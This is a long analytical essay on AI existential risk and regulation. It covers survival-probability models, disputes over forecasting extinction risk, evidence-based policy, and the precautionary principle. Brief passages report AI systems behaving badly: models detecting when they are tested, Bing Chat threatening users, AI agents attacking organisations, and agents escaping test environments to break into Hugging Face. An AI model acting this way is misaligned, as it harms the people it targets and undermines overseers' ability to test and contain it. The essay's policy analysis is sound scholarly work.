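The model resembles slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of one another, where disaster gets through only if the holes line up. Humanity survives if any one story comes true. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the chances of the four stories, each estimated on the assumption that the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is

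$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4).$$

If each story has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each story a 90% chance gets a risk of one in ten thousand, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. Moderate disagreements about each story multiply into a very large disagreement about the risk, which may help explain why informed people give such different figures.

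Since the four factors multiply, the value of a technical plateau depends on how well the other safeguards work. The formula gives these chances of destruction:

| Chance of a technical plateau | If each other story has a 10% chance | If each other story has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 7.3% | 1.25% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.13% |

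Doubling one's confidence that AI will level off, from 40% to 80%, cuts the estimated risk of destruction by two-thirds. Someone who gives every other story an even chance would have to be more than 92% sure of a plateau to bring that risk below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues similarly note that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of succeeding to keep the risk below 5%.

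Doubts about language models do not by themselves justify that much confidence in a technical plateau. A technical plateau requires that no method ever produces a system able to destroy humanity, whether the system acts on its own or terrorists misuse it. Someone who is 95% sure that language models will stall, but thinks another method has a 70% chance of eventually producing such a system, should put the chance of a technical plateau below 30%. LeCun is trying to build another method himself, so he can hardly expect a technical plateau.

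Cappelen and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. AI systems might improve one another until they far exceed human intelligence. Even if that doesn't happen, millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could come into conflict with people and win. They also cite scaling laws and acknowledge the familiar objections about planning and the supply of human-written data. They reply that those objections apply more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia.

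That answer shows why the framework is a limited guide to legislation. It defines survival over a few thousand years, a period so long that almost any barrier looks temporary, while a government is choosing rules for the next ten or twenty years. If language models stall and their successors don't arrive until 2060, the delay would make little difference in the taxonomy. It would matter a great deal to legislators, who would have thirty more years to learn what they are regulating.

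The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out a second weakness in the estimates. Humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list, for instance because many rival AI systems hold one another in check. In their published responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubt that it overestimates the risk by much, because they think the four stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive.

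The stories also support different laws. If oversight is the best hope, governments should pay for tools that detect and shut down dangerous systems. If alignment is, the priority is research into AI goals, and perhaps treating AI systems well enough that they have no cause for conflict. A cultural plateau would require a worldwide ban, which Cappelen and colleagues think is most likely to follow a serious accident. They suggest that people who favour a ban should prepare to use accidents politically. Such people may even have reason to prefer laws that make companies liable for accidents over licences that prevent them.

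Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied that a regulator who keeps the rules loose in the hope of a useful disaster treats the victims as mere means to an end. Her objection does not apply to everything the three philosophers propose. In their answer to two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, they wrote that they do not support causing accidents, only pushing hard for a ban after one happens. The idea had a small and discouraging test in 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations and the White House obtained a voluntary agreement rather than a ban.

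If AI capabilities plateaued, by contrast, very little would need to be done to prevent extinction. Safety work could then concentrate on malfunctions, misinformation, and overdependence on machines. Rules based on present harm would therefore remain justified even in the most sceptical scenario.

Vredenburgh doubts that a plateau would remove even the risk of catastrophe. She compares Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks spent decades reducing their cash reserves, and for most of that time nothing went wrong because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. No single bank caused the crash that followed. AI systems of fixed ability, spread through government, finance and the armed forces, could make society fragile in the same way. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now run, in which regulators work out how a system would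 cope with a sudden shock. She admits that no one has yet developed such tests for AI.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that such a case would not be a technical plateau by their definition. If relatively weak systems drive humanity to extinction over several centuries, those systems were powerful enough to do it. This keeps the taxonomy consistent but makes a plateau much less reassuring. Test scores could stay flat for twenty years and a government would still not know whether it had reached a technical plateau, because that would also depend on how its institutions had come to rely on existing systems.

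## Can governments justify acting on risks that nobody can measure?

A strict rule on AI is justified only if the chance of catastrophe is high enough to outweigh the rule's burdens, so anyone who proposes one needs some idea of that chance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a figure a government should act on. They say forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses, which people trust too readily once they are given as percentages. They accept such forecasts as academic work and as an aid to private decisions, but object to states using them to restrict what people may do.

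### Three ways to defend a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by generalising from past cases, deducing it from a theory, or appealing to personal judgement.

Induction requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers have millions of drivers to learn from, and switching from one data set to another might change their estimates by 20%. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit to past failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. People have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties as reference classes for extinction from AI. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether its makers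 would lose control of it.

Scientists can deduce the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns are how technology will progress and how societies will govern it.

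When a risk can't be measured, governments have to rely on judgement, and forecasters disagree widely about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants explained their reasoning at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models behind it, only the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

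Track records might show whom to believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they cannot expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never gives a figure below $\epsilon = 1\%$. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two forecast different events. G's floor matters for only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the events, and on those G loses about $\epsilon$ per event under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. The average gap across all events is therefore of order $\epsilon^2$. Luck moves an average over $N$ events by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, so F's advantage becomes visible only when

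$$N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 100{,}000{,}000.$$

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number is about a trillion.

These huge numbers depend on how the test is set up. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions give F a 95% chance of outscoring G. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Exaggeration of rare risks can therefore be detected in principle, though Narayanan and Kapoor say it can't. But doing well on a thousand questions about rare floods and bank failures would not show that a forecaster has any skill at predicting extinction from AI, so their point about reference classes still holds.

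Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe the technology can change the world, and those who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside biases in the other direction because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it cannot show that the estimates are inflated. They would also trust superforecasters over AI experts, but the two groups' records since 2022 give little reason to do so.

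In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replied that explicit probabilities let the public see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree for milestones such as test scores or economic effects, because anyone can check those forecasts once their dates arrive.

### Does multiplying the parts give a usable number?

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He thinks forecasters can estimate the chance of extinction from AI by breaking it into parts that do have precedents. Somebody has to build AI with general abilities beyond those of humans ($A$), its goals have to conflict with human interests ($M$), and humanity has to die out as a result ($E$). The probability of this sequence is

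$$P(A)\times P(M \mid A)\times P(E \mid A, M),$$

where each later term assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Tokson supports the first step by pointing to chess, Go and the many tests on which AI already beats the average person. He supports the second with examples of AI systems that met their goals in ways nobody wanted, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. He also cites the long record of companies and employees who failed to serve the people they worked for. For the last step, he cites species that died out when humans or other invaders arrived.

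The precedents become less informative at each step. Engineers noticed the misbehaving systems and could switch them off, but they might not manage either with a system more capable than they are. Unlike people building AI, the extinct animals didn't design their competitors or have a chance to test them first. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, makes a similar point about data on deaths. A trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

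Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors, as it did for the four survival stories. If someone thinks each of the three probabilities lies between 5% and 50%, the product lies between 0.0125% and 12.5%, a thousandfold range. If the three errors were independent, they would partly offset one another and the plausible range would narrow to roughly 0.05% to 3%, but they probably aren't. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration distrusted predictions of rapid change in general, and someone with that outlook will give lower estimates for all three probabilities.

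Even so, the exercise can settle some decisions. The hypothetical strict rule in the previous section was worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 9.6%. The narrower range lies entirely below that figure, so a person who accepted it would reject the rule. The wider range extends to 12.5%, so someone who accepted that range could not use it alone to decide on the rule.

Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the components are uncertain by orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. For example, if the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 2.8%, even though three of the four possibilities are far lower. The average is still the right number for a legislator who wants to minimise expected harm, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. But it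 depends almost entirely on the highest of the four values, which usually has the least evidence behind it. Raising that value from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the average.

Tokson's method also covers only one route to disaster. A low product doesn't show that there is little risk from the slow weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes, or from terrorists who use AI that works as its makers intended. His reply rebuts the claim that history is no guide at all, but it doesn't produce a number precise enough to justify a costly restriction.

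### Does legitimacy require agreement about the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, above all to the people the policy would burden. They give the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. Companies and individuals who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger that others only predict.

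In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens should settle basic political questions by appealing to common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. He was mainly concerned with constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to ordinary regulation, where legislators disagree about facts all the time.

Tokson replies that their principle would invalidate much existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified organisms when they could only estimate the dangers or guess at them. He grants that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but he thinks regulators should not have to wait for an exact figure.

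Taken literally, the principle would rule out too much, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many laws on banking, drugs and the environment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to hold it that strictly. They say explanation matters most when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls unevenly, and that forecasts behind "lower-stakes policy interventions" need not satisfy every reasonable person. On this reading, heavier burdens need stronger justification. Tokson's examples do not refute that version. Under it, a government could require incident reports on modest evidence but would need much more to ban a line of research.

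The harder problem for the principle is that governments also make a choice when they do nothing. If a company releases a dangerous system, the people it might harm have not agreed to the risk. A government that allows the release relies on the belief that the risk is acceptably small, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Few liberals accept in general the reply that the state wrongs people only when it coerces them, and not when it fails to protect them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill let society intervene wherever there is "a definite risk of damage" to others.

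Mill's word "definite" gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because they deny that the risk from AI is definite. But if both a ban and the absence of restrictions depend on disputed beliefs, legitimacy alone can't decide between them, and the choice depends on the default. Their default is freedom, which is a reasonable presumption against heavy restrictions but a much weaker one against requiring a large company to record what went wrong.

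They weaken their own position when they add that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, since that is also a prediction about an event without precedent. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty cuts both ways, and that policies should be helpful whether the risk is high or negligible. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project similarly objects to setting "speculative" risks apart and giving them lower priority.

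### The evidence dilemma

Governments that want to wait for better evidence also face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but it emphasizes how slowly evidence about the risks emerges while AI systems improve. The report, which over 100 experts helped prepare, recommends no particular policy.

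Part of the difficulty is that computer scientists can't yet show that an AI system meets a numerical standard of reliability, as engineers often have to do for systems in mature industries where failures can kill. Tests before release predict behaviour in real use poorly, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In one experiment, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

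Outsiders' limited access also makes the risks hard to measure. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, the problems that appeared during development and the results of internal tests. They also use internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine. Independent researchers can't easily repeat the work, since building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

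Companies are already deciding how much risk is acceptable without good measurements. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check such decisions before release. If governments hold back because a risk is unmeasured, the decision passes to firms that are no better able to measure it and that profit from the release.

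### Who controls the evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof favours whoever controls the evidence, because companies can delay regulation by not producing or publishing the evidence that would justify it. The evidence dilemma looks worst if governments cannot affect how quickly evidence becomes available, an assumption the paper rejects.

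Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A firm that looks carefully for hazards may therefore end up worse off than one that doesn't.

Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI describes a May incident involving RubyGems that OpenAI did not report, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the duty to report may partly explain OpenAI's silence, so the silence doesn't prove bad faith. But it shows that outsiders may learn little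 even where a reporting law exists.

Even when nobody hides anything, a clean safety record can mislead. It is weak evidence against a rare disaster, and AI's record is short. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine in a row.

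Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research while they fought regulation. That history can't establish that AI is dangerous. It is a reason to question the motives behind such calls, although careful people who don't yet know the answer ask for more evidence too.

Casper and colleagues also criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan. The article called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its milestones too vague to act on and objected that five of its authors had company ties that it did not disclose.

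In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, again including Narayanan, published a fuller version of their position that addressed much of this criticism. They listed their company ties, acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to tell the public more about safety, and monitor harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who could break a company's terms of service by testing whether its safeguards hold.

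Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering leading models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had at least part of 14 and the United Kingdom had one.

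The two groups still disagree about how to judge the evidence once they have it. Bommasani and his co-authors want policy to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. This keeps governments from blaming AI for old problems, but someone has to measure the added danger, often with information only the developer has. The result also depends on the baseline, and some companies compare a new model with models already on the market. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, every step looks small, yet the risk ends up at 2.6 times its starting level.

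They also differ over thresholds based on computing power or cost. Bommasani's group warns against relying on them alone, because they are poor measures of danger. Casper and colleagues reply that a poor threshold does little damage when crossing it only means registering a model, since a company just above the threshold would only fill in some unnecessary forms.

They are right about registration but too relaxed about some of their other proposals. An independent risk assessment can take months, and their proposal to let courts compare a company's safety records with its rivals' could greatly increase the damages it has to pay. Such rules may well be worthwhile, but they burden companies more than paperwork does and need stronger justification.

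### Which measures need a probability?

The burden of a measure therefore largely determines how much a government has to know about the chance of catastrophe before adopting it.

| Measure | What a government has to believe | Does it need a probability of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, published safety tests | Developers have information that others need | No |
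| Secure testing, liability for damage | AI already causes harm | No |
| Better protection for hospitals, power grids and software | Attacks happen with or without AI | No |
| Independent assessment before release | Assessors find enough to be worth the delay | A rough one, if the delay is long |
| Restrictions on open models | Release adds a serious danger that nobody can undo | An estimate of the added risk |
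| Limits on capability, or a halt to development | Catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh large lost benefits | Yes, unless the government uses a decision rule without probabilities |

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of the first three rows. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and call for resilience and better measurement of what AI is doing now.

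Misuse is also easier to study than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. Researchers can at least look for evidence of which side gains more in hacking, though Bengio and colleagues consider this still uncertain.

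For measures in between, a government may need only enough confidence about whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below a threshold, not a precise figure. Suppose a rule costs 1 more than the present harm it prevents, and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do damage of 1,000. It is worth adopting if that chance exceeds 0.2%. If the tournament's extinction figures stand in for the chance of catastrophe, the median AI expert (3%) and the median superforecaster (0.38%) should both support the rule, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Neither should support the strict rule, which has a threshold of 9.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that both medians might be far too high, and nobody can prove otherwise, but the case for the rule requires only that the chance exceeds 0.2%, which is a much weaker claim than an exact forecast.

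Reporting rules alone would be a poor defence if the risk turned out to be high, because a regulator could receive an accurate report of a danger and have no power to stop it. Severe limits on development would address that, but the case for them depends on the probability of harm, which forecasters are least able to estimate. Tokson avoids this problem by using maximin, a rule that compares only the worst outcome of each option and so needs no probabilities.

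## What does the precautionary principle require, and does it give usable advice about AI?

Maximin is one of the strictest rules people mean by the precautionary principle. All versions of the principle concern protecting against serious harm that scientists have not yet proved will occur. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, trace its first explicit mention in an international text to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Governments have since appealed to it in many directives without agreeing on its wording, which largely determines what it would mean for AI.

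### Three texts with a common structure

Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, opens with two of the best-known versions of the principle. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, concerns "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Under it, states facing such threats should not treat a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established".

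The European Commission set out its own version of the principle in a February 2000 communication, which says the European Union may act when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". Officials must keep their measures proportionate, examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new data arrive.

Steel describes the structure of any such rule as a "tripod": a condition about harm, a condition about knowledge, and a recommended precaution.

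| | How bad must the harm be? | How much evidence? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty is enough | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Somebody should take precautions |
| European Commission, 2000 | Incompatible with the level of protection the EU has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern | Officials may take proportionate measures and must review them |

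Changing the harm the principle covers, the evidence it requires, or the action it demands can make it stronger or weaker. A strong version for AI might forbid anyone to train a model that could conceivably cause mass death. A milder one might require a developer to restrict access to a model if tests give some evidence that it helps people attack power grids. Both are precautionary, but a company could comply with the milder rule and continue nearly all its work.

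Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar add that versions of the principle also differ over who must prove what. Nobody can yet prove an AI model safe to a numerical standard, so a rule requiring developers to do so would amount to a ban for now. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would seldom succeed before its release.

The two philosophers class the Wingspread version as strong and the Commission's as moderate. They read Wingspread as requiring measures, usually prohibitions, whenever severe damage is merely possible, whatever the cost. Their reading is stricter than the text, which mentions neither prohibitions nor cost. However, critics usually attack the stricter reading, and some campaigners hold it.

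### Does the principle forbid everything?

Critics argue that the weak form of the precautionary principle is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong form contradicts itself. Steel calls this the dilemma objection.

The charge of triviality is easier to answer. The tobacco companies' calls for more research show that the demand for proof does need rejecting. Steel treats that rejection as a "meta" principle, which limits the decision rules a government may use but does not determine which policy it should choose. The principle excludes any rule under which scientific uncertainty leads to endless delay. Under it, a legislature cannot reject an AI reporting law merely because nobody has proved that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the principle does not help the legislature choose between a reporting law and a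 ban.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has argued for more than two decades that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. In *Precautions & nature* he calls its strongest forms incoherent. Suppose a government adopts the principle by forbidding any step that might cause a catastrophe. Training a more capable AI model might cause one, so the principle forbids it. But a ban on training might also cause one, if a pandemic then killed millions of people whom AI-designed vaccines would have saved, or if a dictatorship built the technology first. The principle therefore forbids the ban too, which leaves the government no permitted option.

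One way to repair the principle is to require a minimum standard of plausibility, which rules out fantasies. Hopster lists several names for this standard, including the "anti-paranoia requirement". But Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of a precaution meet the same standard. That can happen with AI, since a war between rival states over AI is at least as easy to imagine as a takeover by machines.

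Steel also rejects the idea of considering only the danger that prompted the precaution. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection must also consider that overuse breeds resistant bacteria, and an AI safety agency must likewise consider the medicines it would delay. The principle that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it doesn't justify ignoring these side effects either. A regulation is something a government does, so under that principle the harm it causes would count more heavily than the harm it fails to prevent.

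Rupert Read, a philosopher who has written on precaution with the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, gives a more practical answer. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he argues that someone who never leaves home for fear of traffic is not being cautious, since a life indoors has its own dangers. Read asks which course is cautious "on balance". This is sensible advice, but it brings back the weighing of risks that the strong principle was supposed to replace.

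### Steel's test of consistency

Steel repairs the principle by dividing the old legal idea of proportionality into two more exact requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires a government choosing among several consistent precautions to prefer the less costly.

The strong rule, which bans an AI activity on the mere possibility of catastrophe, fails the consistency test because the ban might also lead to catastrophe, so the rule would prohibit the ban too. A more modest rule passes: "Where there is some scientific evidence that AI agents can escape from test environments, developers must isolate them properly." OpenAI's agents provided that evidence when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody has comparable evidence that isolating agents leads to disaster. Efficiency then favours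 the cheapest form of isolation that works.

A halt to the development of more capable models is harder to assess. The evidence that advanced AI might escape human control consists of theory, analogy and some worrying laboratory results, and the evidence that a halt by one country might hand dangerous power to another is similar, with worrying history in place of the laboratory results. A standard of evidence low enough for the first danger to meet may therefore be low enough for the second. A halt can still pass Steel's test, but its advocates have to show that their evidence is better than their opponents', or design the halt so that it also binds rivals. Steel gives preemptive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, as an example of a policy that may fail the test altogether. A halt that one state enforced by threatening to bomb another's computers would face much the same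 difficulty.

### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the principle in another way in 2006. He asks us to choose between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If nobody can tell you the odds, the second gamble is the sensible choice, and maximin selects it too.

Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who defended maximin for choosing principles of justice. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets them out. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about any gains beyond those that the safe option guarantees, and can hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternative. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Steel reads him as also requiring that the precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe. Two quite different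 AI policies fare as follows:

| Condition | Incident reports and secure testing | A worldwide halt to more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | True of extinction, less true of hacking | True of extinction |
| The threat is realistic | Yes | Probably, though sceptics disagree |
| The worst outcome is unacceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Society gives up little that it values | Yes | No |
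| The precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe | No | Only if the halt lasts and nobody cheats |

No proposed AI policy meets every condition. The cheap measures cannot guarantee safety, and a measure that might guarantee it would be very expensive. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein disagrees even in that case, because he expects higher energy prices to cause unemployment and poverty.

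Steel also objects that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision. Several rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it when safety is certain and requires giving up almost nothing, so the easy case doesn't show what to do when safety requires a large sacrifice. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, using examples of safe practice in navigation to argue that precaution has no single core.

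Sunstein himself now gives maximin a limited role. He rejects the criticism that it assumes an infinite dislike of risk, because that criticism presupposes probabilities that nobody has. He also thinks regulators can often judge, without probabilities, how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what society would lose by guarding against it. In his view, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and the two offer roughly similar gains. If the worst cases are about equally bad and one option has a far better best case, he would choose that option.

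He also shows how maximin can ruin a society that applies it to every risk. If a government faced a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and a thousand lesser but still terrible dangers that were up to 90% likely, spending whatever it took on the catastrophes might leave nothing for the other dangers. The same problem applies to AI, because legislators also have to prepare for pandemics, nuclear war and extreme weather, and advocates of preparing for each can describe a worst case.

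A regulator can often avoid maximin altogether. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, but the regulator cannot tell where in that range they will fall. The rule is still worth adopting because even its lowest benefit exceeds its cost. Many modest AI rules may be like this.

Sunstein's position on stronger measures is less clear. He warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money, so the condition about gains is not met. Yet he ends by listing AI among the problems for which strong protective measures are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. The two statements are compatible, because a strong measure need not eliminate the worst case, but they give a regulator little guidance on how strong a measure to choose.

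### Maximin can count against regulation

Tokson is more definite, calling AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin, which he defines as choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. He supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of frontier models.

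The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, because maximin ignores how likely an outcome is. The strict rule invented earlier costs 50, prevents present harm worth 2, and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do damage of 1,000. The worst case is a loss of 1,002 without the rule and 1,050 with it, since catastrophe is still possible, so maximin rejects the rule. It would do so even if the rule cut the chance of catastrophe by 99%, because making catastrophe less likely doesn't change the worst case.

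Applied strictly, maximin supports a precaution against catastrophe only if the precaution is certain to work, which is the condition given in the table. SB 1047 could not have made catastrophe impossible, and neither could any other rule in a single country.

Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. Other surveys have found much lower figures, including a median of 3% among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A legislator who trusts the 10% figure does not need maximin, because the strict rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 9.6%.

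His case is better understood as an argument for giving extra weight to bad outcomes when the odds are unclear. He concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers think AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, which a strict follower of maximin could not say. So he accepts some trade-offs between safety and other goods. Philosophers have argued since 2006 about whether a precautionary principle can allow such trade-offs.

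### Peterson's theorems, in plain steps

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) claims that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, and proves two theorems to support this. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025, *Philosophy of Science*) proves both theorems from weaker assumptions.

One theorem concerns a rule that ranks policies only by their total chance of catastrophe. Suppose that AI policy A carries a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of killing everyone, while policy B carries a 1% chance of killing a tenth and a 2% chance of killing everyone. The rule treats them as equally good because the total is 3% for both, but almost everyone would agree that B is worse because the worse disaster is more likely. A defender of the rule can avoid this problem with a fairly small change,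 by ranking catastrophes by severity.

The other theorem is more troublesome. It shows that nobody can consistently hold both of these views:

1. When two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, a chooser should reject the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.
2. In at least one such case, the riskier option is acceptable because of its other advantages.

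Put this way, the two views clearly conflict, because the case described in the second is a counterexample to the first. Peterson's original proof was less direct. He assumed that a chooser can rank any two options, and that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly offsets worse prospects among the nonfatal outcomes.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, challenged those assumptions. He argued that Peterson treated uncertainty too narrowly and used an inadequate version of the principle. He also argued that people may be unable to compare fatal and non-fatal outcomes on one scale. If people cannot say how many cured patients would make up for a given chance of extinction, Peterson's exact balance does not exist.

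Stewart's proof avoids most of this dispute. He assumes only that a person facing a set of options finds at least one acceptable, which does not require a complete ranking or an exact balance. The contradiction follows from a single pair of options in which the riskier one is acceptable. Boyer-Kassem could still reply that neither Peterson nor Stewart has stated the principle correctly, but he can no longer rely on incomparable values alone.

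For AI, the theorem forces a choice between keeping the absolute rule and accepting some added risk for large benefits. Suppose that a new model would lead to a cure for malaria but would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that this doubling counts as "sufficiently more likely". The rule would then forbid releasing the model however large its benefits, so anyone who would release it, or a model with the same risk and greater benefits, has to give up the rule. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) reports similar difficulty in combining the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The theorems show that a government cannot promise absolute priority for safety and also promise to consider the benefits. They don't show that caution is irrational, and Peterson does not conclude that the principle is irrelevant.

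Stewart describes a two-step rule. The chooser first considers every probability that the evidence does not rule out, and keeps only the options that are best under at least one of them. The chooser then picks the remaining option whose expected result is least bad under its most unfavourable probability.

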